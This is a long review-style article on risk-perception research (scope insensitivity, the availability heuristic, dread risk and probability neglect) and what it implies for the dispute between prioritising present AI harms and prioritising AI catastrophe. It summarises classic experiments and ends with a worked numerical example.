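# Risk perception and the choice between present AI harms and AI catastrophe

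## The dispute and the four tendencies

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some point to present harms, the damage AI systems already do, such as discriminatory decisions, deepfakes, fraud, job loss and harm to vulnerable chatbot users. Others point to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes research on risk perception as the study of the judgements people make when asked to characterize and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies. People on both sides have used this research to argue that the other side's worry comes from a known error in such judgements. Four tendencies recur in these arguments: scope insensitivity, the availability heuristic, dread risk and probability neglect.

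### The two camps

The present-harms camp would prioritize the harms AI already causes. A typical concern is a hiring program that learned from a firm's past decisions and now marks down women who apply. The catastrophic-risk camp would prioritize the risk of an AI catastrophe. Its typical concern is an AI system that surpasses human ability, pursues a goal its makers never intended, and that nobody can switch off.

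The two camps draw on two research traditions, AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety tradition to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. Safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers more often attribute the same failure to social and technical systems that perpetuate old inequities. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the labels "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" for convenience. These labels fit the two camps only roughly, since many safety researchers work on the security of systems already in use. The camp names used here refer to what people would prioritize,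 whatever their profession.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the conflict as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. Two people can agree that biased hiring software and an AI takeover are both bad and still quarrel over the next research grant. The distraction hypothesis (the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention or resources away from present harms) makes sense only if those resources are limited.

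Open hostility between the traditions is rare in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as radical confrontation. Most of the disengaged papers probably had no reason to engage, since an audit of a credit-scoring tool, for example, does not need to discuss extinction.

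Many people hold both concerns. Roytburg and Miller sorted the researchers behind 6,442 conference papers by the safety and ethics keywords in their work. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one category. Yet of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 51% were classed as mixed. One keyword from the other field is enough for that label, so the 51% probably overstates how many work seriously on both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find that the two traditions share problems, with substantial overlap on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

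### The four tendencies

**Scope insensitivity** is the tendency for concern, or willingness to pay, to grow much less than proportionally with the number of people or things at stake. Someone who gives $20 after a flood leaves ten families homeless might give $25 after a flood leaves a thousand families homeless, although a proportional gift would be $2,000. Slovic (2024) writes in *Valuing life* that people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but value the same life less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy.

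**The availability heuristic** is judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe a person estimating the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling heart attacks among acquaintances. The shortcut usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when an event is memorable for reasons other than its frequency.

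**Dread risk** is the group of qualities that make a hazard feel riskier than its death toll alone would, such as being uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* contrasts plane crashes, which kill many people suddenly and in one place, with heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more but one at a time. It also notes that drivers are more afraid of a stranger using a phone in the next car than of using their own phone while driving.

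**Probability neglect** is reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes people who take the train after an airliner has crashed, even though some of them acknowledge that the risk of flying is very small. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* gives the example of parents who keep their children home at Halloween for fear of razor blades in the sweets. Probability neglect can also lower concern, because people sometimes treat a risk as nonexistent when its likelihood over a lifetime is far from trivial.

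Affect, the quick feeling of good or bad that something evokes and that people use to judge its risk, connects several of these tendencies. Sunstein reports that people attend least to differences in probability when an outcome stirs strong emotion, and strong emotion also makes events easier to remember. A televised plane crash is therefore both dreadful and easy to recall, and the fear it causes can keep people from considering the odds. Anyone who attributes a worry about flying, or about AI, to one tendency has to separate its effect from those of the others.

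### What makes a tendency an error

Judging a reaction too strong or too weak requires some idea of how strong it should be. The usual standard is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible outcome (*x<sub>i</sub>*) by its probability (*p<sub>i</sub>*) and adding the products. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 has an expected loss of 90 cents. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.9 cents.

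Sunstein uses these two gambles to show what the standard theory of rational choice permits. A person might pay $100 to remove the 1-in-1,000 risk, far more than the expected loss of 90 cents. That person may simply be risk-averse, or willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a large one. Risk aversion departs from expected value in dollars but fits expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by how much it matters to the person facing it. The theory cannot easily accommodate someone who pays $100 to remove the 1-in-1,000 risk and the same amount to remove the 1-in-100,000 risk. The sign of probability neglect is a reaction that hardly changes when the probability changes a hundredfold, not strong fear by itself.

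Expected value doubles when the number of deaths doubles and halves when the probability halves, so scope insensitivity and probability neglect both depart directly from this standard. The availability heuristic produces a simpler mistake, a wrong belief about how often something happens. Anyone can check such a belief against the true frequency where one exists, but none exists for human extinction.

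Dread is the hardest to classify. If only the number of deaths counts, extra fear of an imposed or catastrophic hazard is a mistake. But a person may reasonably think that an imposed danger is worse than a chosen one. Sunstein generally sides with experts who count statistical deaths, but he grants that ordinary people sometimes care rationally about values that experts disregard.

*Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) sets out several rival views of how a response to lives in danger should grow with the number of victims. Its formulas have the form R = X × N^b, where R is the response, X is the response to one victim, N is the number of victims, and b is an exponent that sets how fast the response grows with N.

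- With b equal to 1, every life counts the same, and a hundred times as many victims call for a hundred times the response. For a fixed probability this agrees with expected value.
- With b above 1 once N passes a threshold, the response grows faster than the number of victims, because losses on that scale threaten the survival of the whole group.
- With b between 0 and 1, the response lags behind the numbers. At b = 0.5, a hundred times as many victims bring only ten times the response. Dickert and colleagues treat this as a description of what people often do and as a departure from both of the principles above.

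They also mention the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that the values of saving different lives can be meaningfully added together. Taurek would give each person an equal chance of being saved, so someone who can save either one person or fifty should flip a coin. His followers would not consider indifference to numbers an error. Someone who accepts the survival threshold would think it right to give human extinction more weight than its death toll alone would justify, even though this would look like an overreaction by a strict head count.

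Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Under uncertainty, he writes, people might do well to focus on the worst case and follow maximin, a precautionary principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe is a matter of risk or uncertainty. If no one can assign it a meaningful probability, a person who worries about the outcome without asking about the odds is not obviously making a mistake. But maximin gives less help than it seems to when every option has a terrible worst case.

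People who agree to compare harms by expected value can still disagree about which concern should come first, because they start from different probabilities. As an illustration, if AI had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, which would outweigh a great many present harms. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, the expected loss would be 80 lives.

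### Vivid harms and present harms

A harm is present if it is already happening, and vivid if people can easily picture it and it stirs strong feeling. These are different properties, and whether they go together is an empirical question. If present harms were always vivid and a future catastrophe always abstract, availability and affect would favour the present-harms camp, and concern about extinction would always be too weak.

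Algorithmic discrimination is a present harm that can be hard to see. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European Union non-discrimination law, describes automated discrimination as more abstract, subtle and intangible than the traditional kind. Workers who see colleagues promoted, or shoppers who compare supermarket prices, get some sense of whether they are being treated fairly. A person rejected by an algorithm may have nothing to compare and may never learn of the disadvantage. The harm is then visible only in statistics. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a widespread belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save an equal number of statistical ones. If that holds for unfair treatment as well as for deaths, victims of biased software will find it hard to attract help.

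People may also feel less strongly about discrimination by algorithms. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and less likely to find the company legally liable. They suggest that this could weaken collective action against systemic discrimination. Present harms include vivid cases as well as diffuse ones. A deepfake of a named schoolgirl, for example, has an identifiable victim and an image to remember.

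AI catastrophe also varies in how easily people can picture it. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, point out that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may judge AI more dangerous, and that repeated headlines about extinction may make the danger seem real whatever the evidence. Since 2026, news of real incidents has given people more to draw on when they picture a loss of control. But nobody can recall a human extinction, and Davies and Roy-Stang note that this may lead people to underestimate unprecedented global risks. Companies that keep repeating that their products are safe could have a similar effect. These are predictions from a review of the literature on biases, which does not measure which effect is larger. They also concern the kind of takeover shown in films. A slow loss of control, in which institutions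 hand over one decision after another, would be much harder to picture.

The availability heuristic could therefore inflate or deflate concern about either present AI harms or AI catastrophe. Anyone who claims that it favours one camp has to specify the harm, the audience and the period.

### The kinds of evidence

An accusation of bias is an argument that people should discount a concern because a psychological tendency, not evidence, produced it. For the accusation to hold, the tendency must exist, affect judgements about AI, move them in the alleged direction, and move them far enough to matter by some defensible standard. Evidence for one of these claims is often irrelevant to the others. Six kinds of evidence bear on them.

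| Kind of evidence | Cause | Size | Real-world relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General experiments on risk | Strong: researchers change one feature, such as the number of lives, and hold the rest fixed | Precise for the task in hand | Indirect: the hazards are not AI, and many choices are hypothetical |
| Experiments on human extinction | Strong for the features that researchers vary, such as how they describe the outcome | Measures shifts in stated judgements | Closer: the outcome is one that the catastrophic-risk camp fears, but participants have no experience of it |
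| Experiments with AI messages | Strong for the effect of a particular message | Mostly short-term changes in concern | Direct in subject, though a single message is unlike years of news |
| Public surveys | Weak: concern may change after an event for several reasons | Good for how many people hold a view | High, subject to the wording of questions and the gap between opinion and action |
| Expert surveys | Weak on why experts believe what they do | Supply probability estimates and the spread of disagreement | High for policy, but expertise in AI does not guarantee skill at forecasting |
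| Published arguments | Show which causes each camp alleges, without testing them | None | Show how people use claims about bias in the actual dispute |

AI catastrophe has no observed frequency, and the estimates in expert surveys are the nearest available substitute. Researchers can compare public concern with these estimates, as they compare fear of flying with crash statistics. The comparison is much less reliable for AI, because an expert's estimate of the risk of extinction is another human judgement, open to the same four tendencies, whereas crash statistics count events that have happened.

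## Experiments on large numbers and small probabilities

Psychologists and economists have studied responses to large numbers and small probabilities for decades, mostly with oil-soaked birds, refugee camps, electric shocks and medicines.

### The bird study

The best-known experiment on scope insensitivity grew out of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected the state of Alaska and the federal government to claim damages for lost nonuse value, the value people place on wildlife they will never hunt, watch or otherwise use. Nonuse value has no market price, so economists estimate it with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay to protect the wildlife. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in North Carolina, to test the method.

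Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people at two shopping malls about migratory waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. A proposed federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. Respondents stated the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. Each person saw one of three versions, which differed in the number of birds the netting would save.

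| Deaths prevented per year | Share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl, as the questionnaire put it | Mean offer | Median offer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | 281 |

A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by 10%, and the team found no significant differences among the three sets of answers. The average offer per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. In the formula that Dickert and colleagues use, R = X × N^b, these averages give an exponent of about 0.02, whereas an exponent of 1 would mean that offers rose in proportion to the number of birds. Desvousges recalled in a later preface that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion experiment compared a programme against small oil spills with one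 against all oil spills, and the results were similar.

Exxon stood to gain if the method failed. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in 2010 that they chose their questions without pressure or guidance from the company. But Desvousges thanks Exxon staff in his preface to the second edition for guidance and comments on all aspects of the research. The funding is a good reason to want confirmation from researchers with no stake in the result, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

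### The dispute over scope tests

The bird study soon affected how economists designed surveys. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended a scope test for surveys of nonuse value. A survey passes if separate groups of respondents give higher values when the injury is greater.

Defenders of contingent valuation, including the economist Richard Carson, replied that well-designed surveys often do find sensitivity to scope, and that careful design can remove many of the method's alleged faults. The bird questionnaire has at least one such fault. It gave percentages as well as counts, and a respondent who looked only at the percentages would have seen a very small share in every version and might reasonably have treated all three as a minor loss to the bird population.

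Boyle adds that a test with separate groups is harder for people than shopping, where they see the alternatives next to each other and can judge how much extra the larger one is worth. A respondent who reads about a single figure, such as 20,000 birds, has nothing to compare it with. Economists have since moved towards choice experiments, in which each respondent sees several levels of damage and chooses among them. Boyle cites one comparison in which a choice experiment showed more sensitivity to scope than a parallel contingent valuation survey. He also cites evidence that choice experiments may overstate what people would really pay by more than contingent valuation surveys do.

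A survey can pass a scope test even if offers rise far less than proportionally. If people offered $25 to save 2,000 birds and $35 to save 200,000, the survey would pass as long as the sample was large enough to make the difference statistically significant. Economic theory does not require proportional offers either. A household that would pay $25 for the smaller number may be unable to pay $2,500 for the larger one, and someone who mainly wants the flock to survive will value the first birds saved more than the last. Offers that rise slowly are therefore weak evidence of a mistake. It is much harder to defend offers that do not rise at all, but Carson replies that such results are less typical than the bird study suggests.

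### Lives saved out of a larger group

These defences of slowly rising offers are weaker when human lives are at stake and the respondent is not paying. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues start from the view that in most circumstances "a life is a life", so saving a given number of people should be worth the same however many others remain in danger. They ran three studies that varied the number in danger.

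In the first experiment, 54 economics students imagined that they were officials of a small country choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would provide clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, and each would save 4,500 lives. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a jobs programme and a road programme, but not with the other water programme. On their rating scale, +6 meant a strong preference for the refugees and −6 a strong preference for the alternative. The average rating was +0.45 for the small camp's programme and −0.20 for the large camp's. At the end, the students answered a direct question about where it was better to save lives. About 44% chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger one, and 42% had no preference, although nearly all had just agreed that both programmes would save the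 same number.

The second study, with 162 students, produced a larger difference. A plane carrying water-purification equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive each day in either a small or a large camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camp and 4.54 for the large one. They would have sent the plane 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed the plane would save more lives in the small camp.

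Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered two sensible reasons for preferring the small camp. Scarce water might cause a riot in a large, desperate crowd, and disease might spread back more easily there. Both dangers would be greatest if the large camp had received almost no other help. But the students marked it down just as much when other countries were already meeting 93% of its need for clean water. Only one participant in the first study had mentioned riots.

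The second study also varied the chance that the equipment would work, from 100% to 60%, which cut the expected number of people kept alive each day from 1,500 to 900. The average benefit rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. Ratings need not fall in exact proportion to the expected number of lives saved, but camp size, which made no difference to the number saved, changed the ratings more than five times as much.

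In the third study, 165 students played the head of a charitable foundation with $10 million to give to a medical institution. They stated the minimum number of lives that a new treatment would have to save to deserve the money. The diseases to be treated killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required the treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median minimums were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives, so they required the same $10 million to save 11 times as many people from the deadliest disease as from the least deadly. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was only 100.

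The pattern weakened when the same students ranked three treatments together. The treatments would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 people, but the one that saved the most people was for the deadliest disease, so it saved the smallest share of that disease's victims. More than 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the share. This agrees with Boyle's point about shops. The result matters for AI because people usually read about one danger at a time, such as a deepfake case one day and a warning about extinction another, and seldom see the numbers side by side.

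### Why large numbers have so little effect

Researchers have offered several explanations, which do not all fit the same results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the bird result to a prototype image. He argued that the question makes people picture a single bird struggling in oil, and that they put a price on how that picture makes them feel. The picture is much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. In a related account, *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing by calculation, which responds to changes in quantity at a fairly constant rate across the whole range, from valuing by feeling, which responds relatively little.

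Another explanation is diminishing sensitivity, in which each addition has less effect than the one before. A second candle makes a dark room noticeably brighter, but a hundred-and-first makes no visible difference. The psychologist S. S. Stevens found that sensations such as brightness grow as a power of the physical stimulus, usually with an exponent below 1. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite experiments by Summers and others in which the perceived size of a war grew with its death toll to the power 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say about three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) When Summers and others expressed the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the losses.

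The same curve appears in prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 description of how people choose under risk. Its value function measures gains and losses from a reference point and flattens as they grow. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 with cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000. Each cut saves 1,000 people, but if the curve has an exponent of 0.32, the first would feel nearly 18 times as valuable as the second.

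The curve may come from experience rather than from a fixed limit on feeling. In a British Academy article, Olivola points out that most deadly events kill very few people and few kill many. People who judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of will therefore distinguish well between small tolls but poorly between large ones. His model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country unused to mass deaths, such as the United Kingdom, than in one where such disasters are common.

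People may also reason in proportions, judging a rescue by the share of the problem it solves. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* lists several studies in which people became less willing to help a fixed number of victims as the total in need grew. It also describes cases in which compassion falls as the number of victims grows. This fall is a different effect from a response that levels off, as is the extra help people give to an identified victim.

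Diminishing sensitivity alone cannot explain the bird study. With an exponent of 0.32, an $80 offer for 2,000 birds would rise to about $350 for 200,000, but the actual average was $88. A prototype image and reasoning in proportions both fit that result better, the latter because all three shares were tiny. Reasoning in proportions also explains why people preferred to help the small refugee camp when the number of lives saved was the same, although diminishing sensitivity can explain that preference too.

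The explanations imply different reactions to AI catastrophe. If people's sensitivity diminishes as the death toll grows, eight billion deaths will feel much less than a million times as bad as eight thousand. Someone who reasons in proportions may respond strongly to a plan that prevents extinction, because it saves everyone at risk, but dismiss a measure that helps 5,000 of the millions of people harmed by biased software. Researchers can test which pattern is stronger by asking people directly about human extinction.

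### Small probabilities and strong feelings

Theories of choice have traditionally assumed that people judge how good or bad each outcome is and how likely it is, then combine the two. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) propose that people also respond to risk emotionally, which can lead them to a different choice. Fear of an electric shock, for example, comes mainly from imagining the shock, and the image is no less painful when the shock is unlikely.

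Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested this idea by comparing outcomes that stir strong feeling with outcomes that stir little. In one experiment, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or 99% chance of either a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 loss. The median payments were as follows.

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
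|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The expected loss in the money gamble is 20 cents at 1% and $19.80 at 99%. People overpaid at the low probability and slightly underpaid at the high one, but they clearly responded to the difference. They responded much less when the outcome was a shock, paying less than 50% more to avoid a 99% chance than a 1% chance. Compared with what they paid to avoid losing $20, they paid seven times as much to avoid the shock at 1% but less at 99%, so the shock was not simply the worse outcome.

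In a similar test for *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1 million, and the question described the cancer either neutrally or as gruesome and painful. Payments to remove the larger risk were much less than ten times those for the smaller one, and they varied least with probability when the description was gruesome. Limited budgets do not explain this well, because for risks this small, expected utility theory implies that people should pay nearly ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, provided the sums remain minor relative to their wealth.

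Part of the evidence has since failed to replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also offered attractive prizes, and participants preferred a prize with little emotional appeal when it was certain but a more exciting one when the chance of winning was low. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated published experiments in many samples and settings, tested this effect again. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page, in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. The result went slightly in the opposite direction, with a standardized effect of −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03).

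Klein and colleagues tested prizes and did not repeat the shock experiment, so their result doesn't show what happens with unpleasant outcomes, which are the relevant ones for AI. In *Money does not stink*, participants gambled with unpleasant odours and with the amounts of money they would have paid to avoid them, and were less sensitive to probability when the stakes were odours. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) describes the same tendency for gains, using a $100 voucher towards a romantic dinner as the emotional prize and a $100 voucher towards an electricity bill as the dull one. The failed replication makes the general claim about attractive prizes doubtful, but the evidence for unpleasant outcomes comes from several separate experiments.

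### Neglect and overweighting

A person who pays $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock might be ignoring the probability or might be treating 1% as if it were much larger. If the chance fell to 0.1%, someone who ignores probability would be just as worried, while someone who overweights small probabilities would worry somewhat less, though still more than they should.

Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, describes overweighting with a weighting function that turns a stated probability *p* into the weight *w(p)* it receives in a decision. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, use this form:

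w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) measures sensitivity to differences in probability and lies between 0 and 1. The parameter δ (delta) raises or lowers the whole curve, and for losses a higher value means more aversion to risk. When both equal 1, each probability receives its true weight. Lower values of γ bend the curve into an inverted S, so that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The table gives the weights when δ is 1.

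| Stated probability | Weight when γ = 1 | Weight when γ = 0.5 | Weight as γ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

With γ at 0.5, going from no risk to a 10% risk adds 25 points of weight, while going from 10% to 20% adds only 8. *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020) gives an intuitive reason for the jump. People picture a safe car when the chance of a crash is 0%, and a crash when the chance is any higher, so they picture nearly the same thing at 10% and 20%. As γ approaches 0, the curve becomes flat between impossibility and certainty, and extreme overweighting of small probabilities becomes complete neglect of how likely the outcome is.

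The two accounts merge at that extreme, so a single pair of payments cannot tell them apart. Suter and colleagues therefore gave each of 82 students many choices. The students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. They then made 44 choices between two medicines with different side effects and 44 matching choices between two gambles, which replaced each side effect with the amount the student would pay to avoid it. Someone whose choices depended only on those amounts and the probabilities would choose the same way in both versions.

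Suppose a student would pay 15 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhoea. One medicine carries a 15% chance of fever and the other a 10% chance of diarrhoea. The expected losses are 2.25 and 2.00 francs, so expected value slightly favours the second medicine. The minimax rule, which is maximin applied to losses, ignores probability. A student who follows it takes the first medicine, because fever is the less unpleasant side effect for that student. Suter and colleagues built most of their problems so that the minimax rule and cumulative prospect theory would often predict different choices. They included probabilities as low as 0.3% and as high as 98%, because the weighting function is steepest near 0% and 100%.

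The students made the same choice in the medical and monetary versions only 54.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The odds of choosing the option with the higher expected value were about twice as high for money as for side effects. Showing the price next to each side effect made no difference, which counts against the idea that people neglect probability merely because side effects are not expressed as numbers.

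Cumulative prospect theory best described a large majority of the students when they chose between monetary losses. The minimax rule best described substantially more of them when they chose between side effects than when they chose between monetary losses. Suter and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Pachur and others that found a sharper split. When choosing between amounts of money, 73% of participants followed a strategy based on expected value, while 76% followed the minimax rule when choosing between medicines. But each participant made too few choices for the researchers to rule out extreme overweighting.

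The results support Sunstein's view that strong feeling can make some people ignore probability altogether. They do not show that everyone does this, or that people would do it when deaths are at stake, since none of the side effects was fatal. The choices were also hypothetical. A person who applied the minimax rule to AI would accept almost any amount of present harm to eliminate even a remote chance of extinction, if some option would eliminate it. A person who only overweighted that chance would still accept less harm to eliminate a risk of 1 in a million than to eliminate a risk of 1 in 100.

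### Rare events learned from experience

In all the probability experiments so far, participants read the odds, but people often have to learn them from experience. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had some participants read a description of two gambles and had others sample outcomes from the same gambles as often as they liked before choosing. Those who read the description tended to overweight rare events, while those who sampled tended to underweight them. The researchers attributed the difference partly to small samples and partly to participants giving more weight to recent outcomes.

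Small samples often miss rare losses. If a gamble has a 5% chance of a loss, a person who samples it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the loss. That person may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the gamble is safe.

Concern about AI can come from descriptions of the risk or from personal experience. Someone who reads an expert's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction may overweight it, while someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years without any disaster may treat the chance of one as close to zero. Those three years also provide very little information about extinction, since nobody could have observed it and gone on using the chatbot. People therefore exaggerate small risks mainly when someone has described the risks to them.

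### A worked example

An invented example shows how these tendencies combine. Suppose one AI-related harm will certainly kill 10,000 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Suppose also that the felt badness of N deaths is N to the power 0.3, close to the exponent for war deaths. Before accounting for probability, 10,000 deaths then feel like 15.8 units of badness and eight billion feel like about 935.

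| Way of judging | 10,000 certain deaths | 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths | Which seems worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10,000 | 8,000,000 | The chance of catastrophe |
| Felt badness, with the true 0.1% | 15.8 | 0.94 | The certain deaths |
| Felt badness, with 0.1% felt as 5% | 15.8 | About 47 | The chance of catastrophe |
| Felt badness, with 0.1% felt as zero | 15.8 | 0 | The certain deaths |

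Scope insensitivity alone reverses the order that expected value gives, and overweighting the small probability restores it. With δ at 1 in the weighting function above, a γ of about 0.43 would make 0.1% feel like 5%. A smaller distortion could be enough, but with an exponent of 0.3, the catastrophe seems worse only if the 0.1% feels like more than about 1.7%. Without overweighting, at the true 0.1% probability, the catastrophe seems worse only if the exponent is above about 0.51.

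In the third row, the catastrophe is worse than the certain deaths by both measures, but it is 800 times as bad by expected value and feels only three times as bad. Even someone who ignored probability and treated the catastrophe as certain would feel it as only 59 times as bad. In this example, the person always takes the catastrophe less seriously, relative to the certain deaths, than its expected value warrants.

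At a lower probability, that can become an exaggeration. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, its expected toll would be 8,000 lives, fewer than the 10,000 certain deaths. A person who ignored probability would still feel the catastrophe as 59 times as bad as those deaths. Whether that person cares too much or too little about extinction depends on the true probability, which the two camps dispute.

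Scope insensitivity therefore reduces concern about catastrophe, while overweighting a small probability or ignoring how small it is increases concern. No general experiment can settle which effect is larger for AI, because the exponent depends on how researchers present the deaths and the felt probability depends on how people learned the odds. To find the net effect, researchers would need to measure both responses in the same people, using questions about AI.

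## Evidence on memorable events and dreaded hazards

When people aren't told the odds of a danger, they judge how common it is largely from the cases they remember, which is the subject of research on availability. Their feelings about the danger also affect how seriously they take it, as studied in research on dread.

### Ease of recall

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the availability heuristic with ten studies of about 1,500 people. Tversky and Kahneman argued that a person can sense how easily examples would come to mind without recalling any, just as someone can see that a puzzle is hard without solving it. One study showed that people can make this judgment quickly and well. Participants saw nine letters and had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across 16 sets of letters, the average guess correlated at 0.96 with the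 number of words that other participants made.

A study of letter-frequency judgments showed how the heuristic can go wrong. In English, the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the third letter of a word than as the first, but people find it easier to think of words by their first letter. Of 152 participants, 105 thought the first position was more common for most of these letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in the first position as in the third. K actually appears about twice as often in the third position as in the first.

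In another study, people heard recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 less famous ones. Of the 99 people who instead judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

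Famous names are easier to recall, and people also recall more of them, so this study cannot show whether people relied on ease or number. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991). They asked people to describe either six occasions when they had behaved assertively, which was easy, or twelve, which was hard. The people who described twelve then rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, despite having recalled twice as many examples. By the same reasoning, someone who easily thinks of two deepfake scandals might judge deepfakes to be more common than someone who has struggled to list ten.

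Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely an unprecedented event is by constructing scenarios, stories that lead from the present to the event. The event seems probable if many scenarios come to mind or if a single one is especially compelling, and impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable one does. A film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war can therefore make such a war seem more likely. Thinking of one scenario may also make it harder to think of others with different endings.

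Experience also limits the scenarios people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about and had trouble imagining a flood unlike any that had occurred. Someone who has seen AI cause only fraud and embarrassing errors might similarly treat those as the worst it can do. Tversky and Kahneman present their account of scenarios as speculation and did not test it in an experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the studies of letters and names.

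### Judged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, compared people's beliefs with US mortality statistics for 41 causes of death. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, chose the more likely cause in each of 106 pairs and said how many times more likely it was. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet fewer than a quarter of either group chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents were 25 times as common as strokes.

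In another experiment, students estimated the number of deaths from each cause. The researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, to give them a sense of scale. The table shows that group's average estimates for some of the causes. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by actual |
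|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | About 190 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4.2 |
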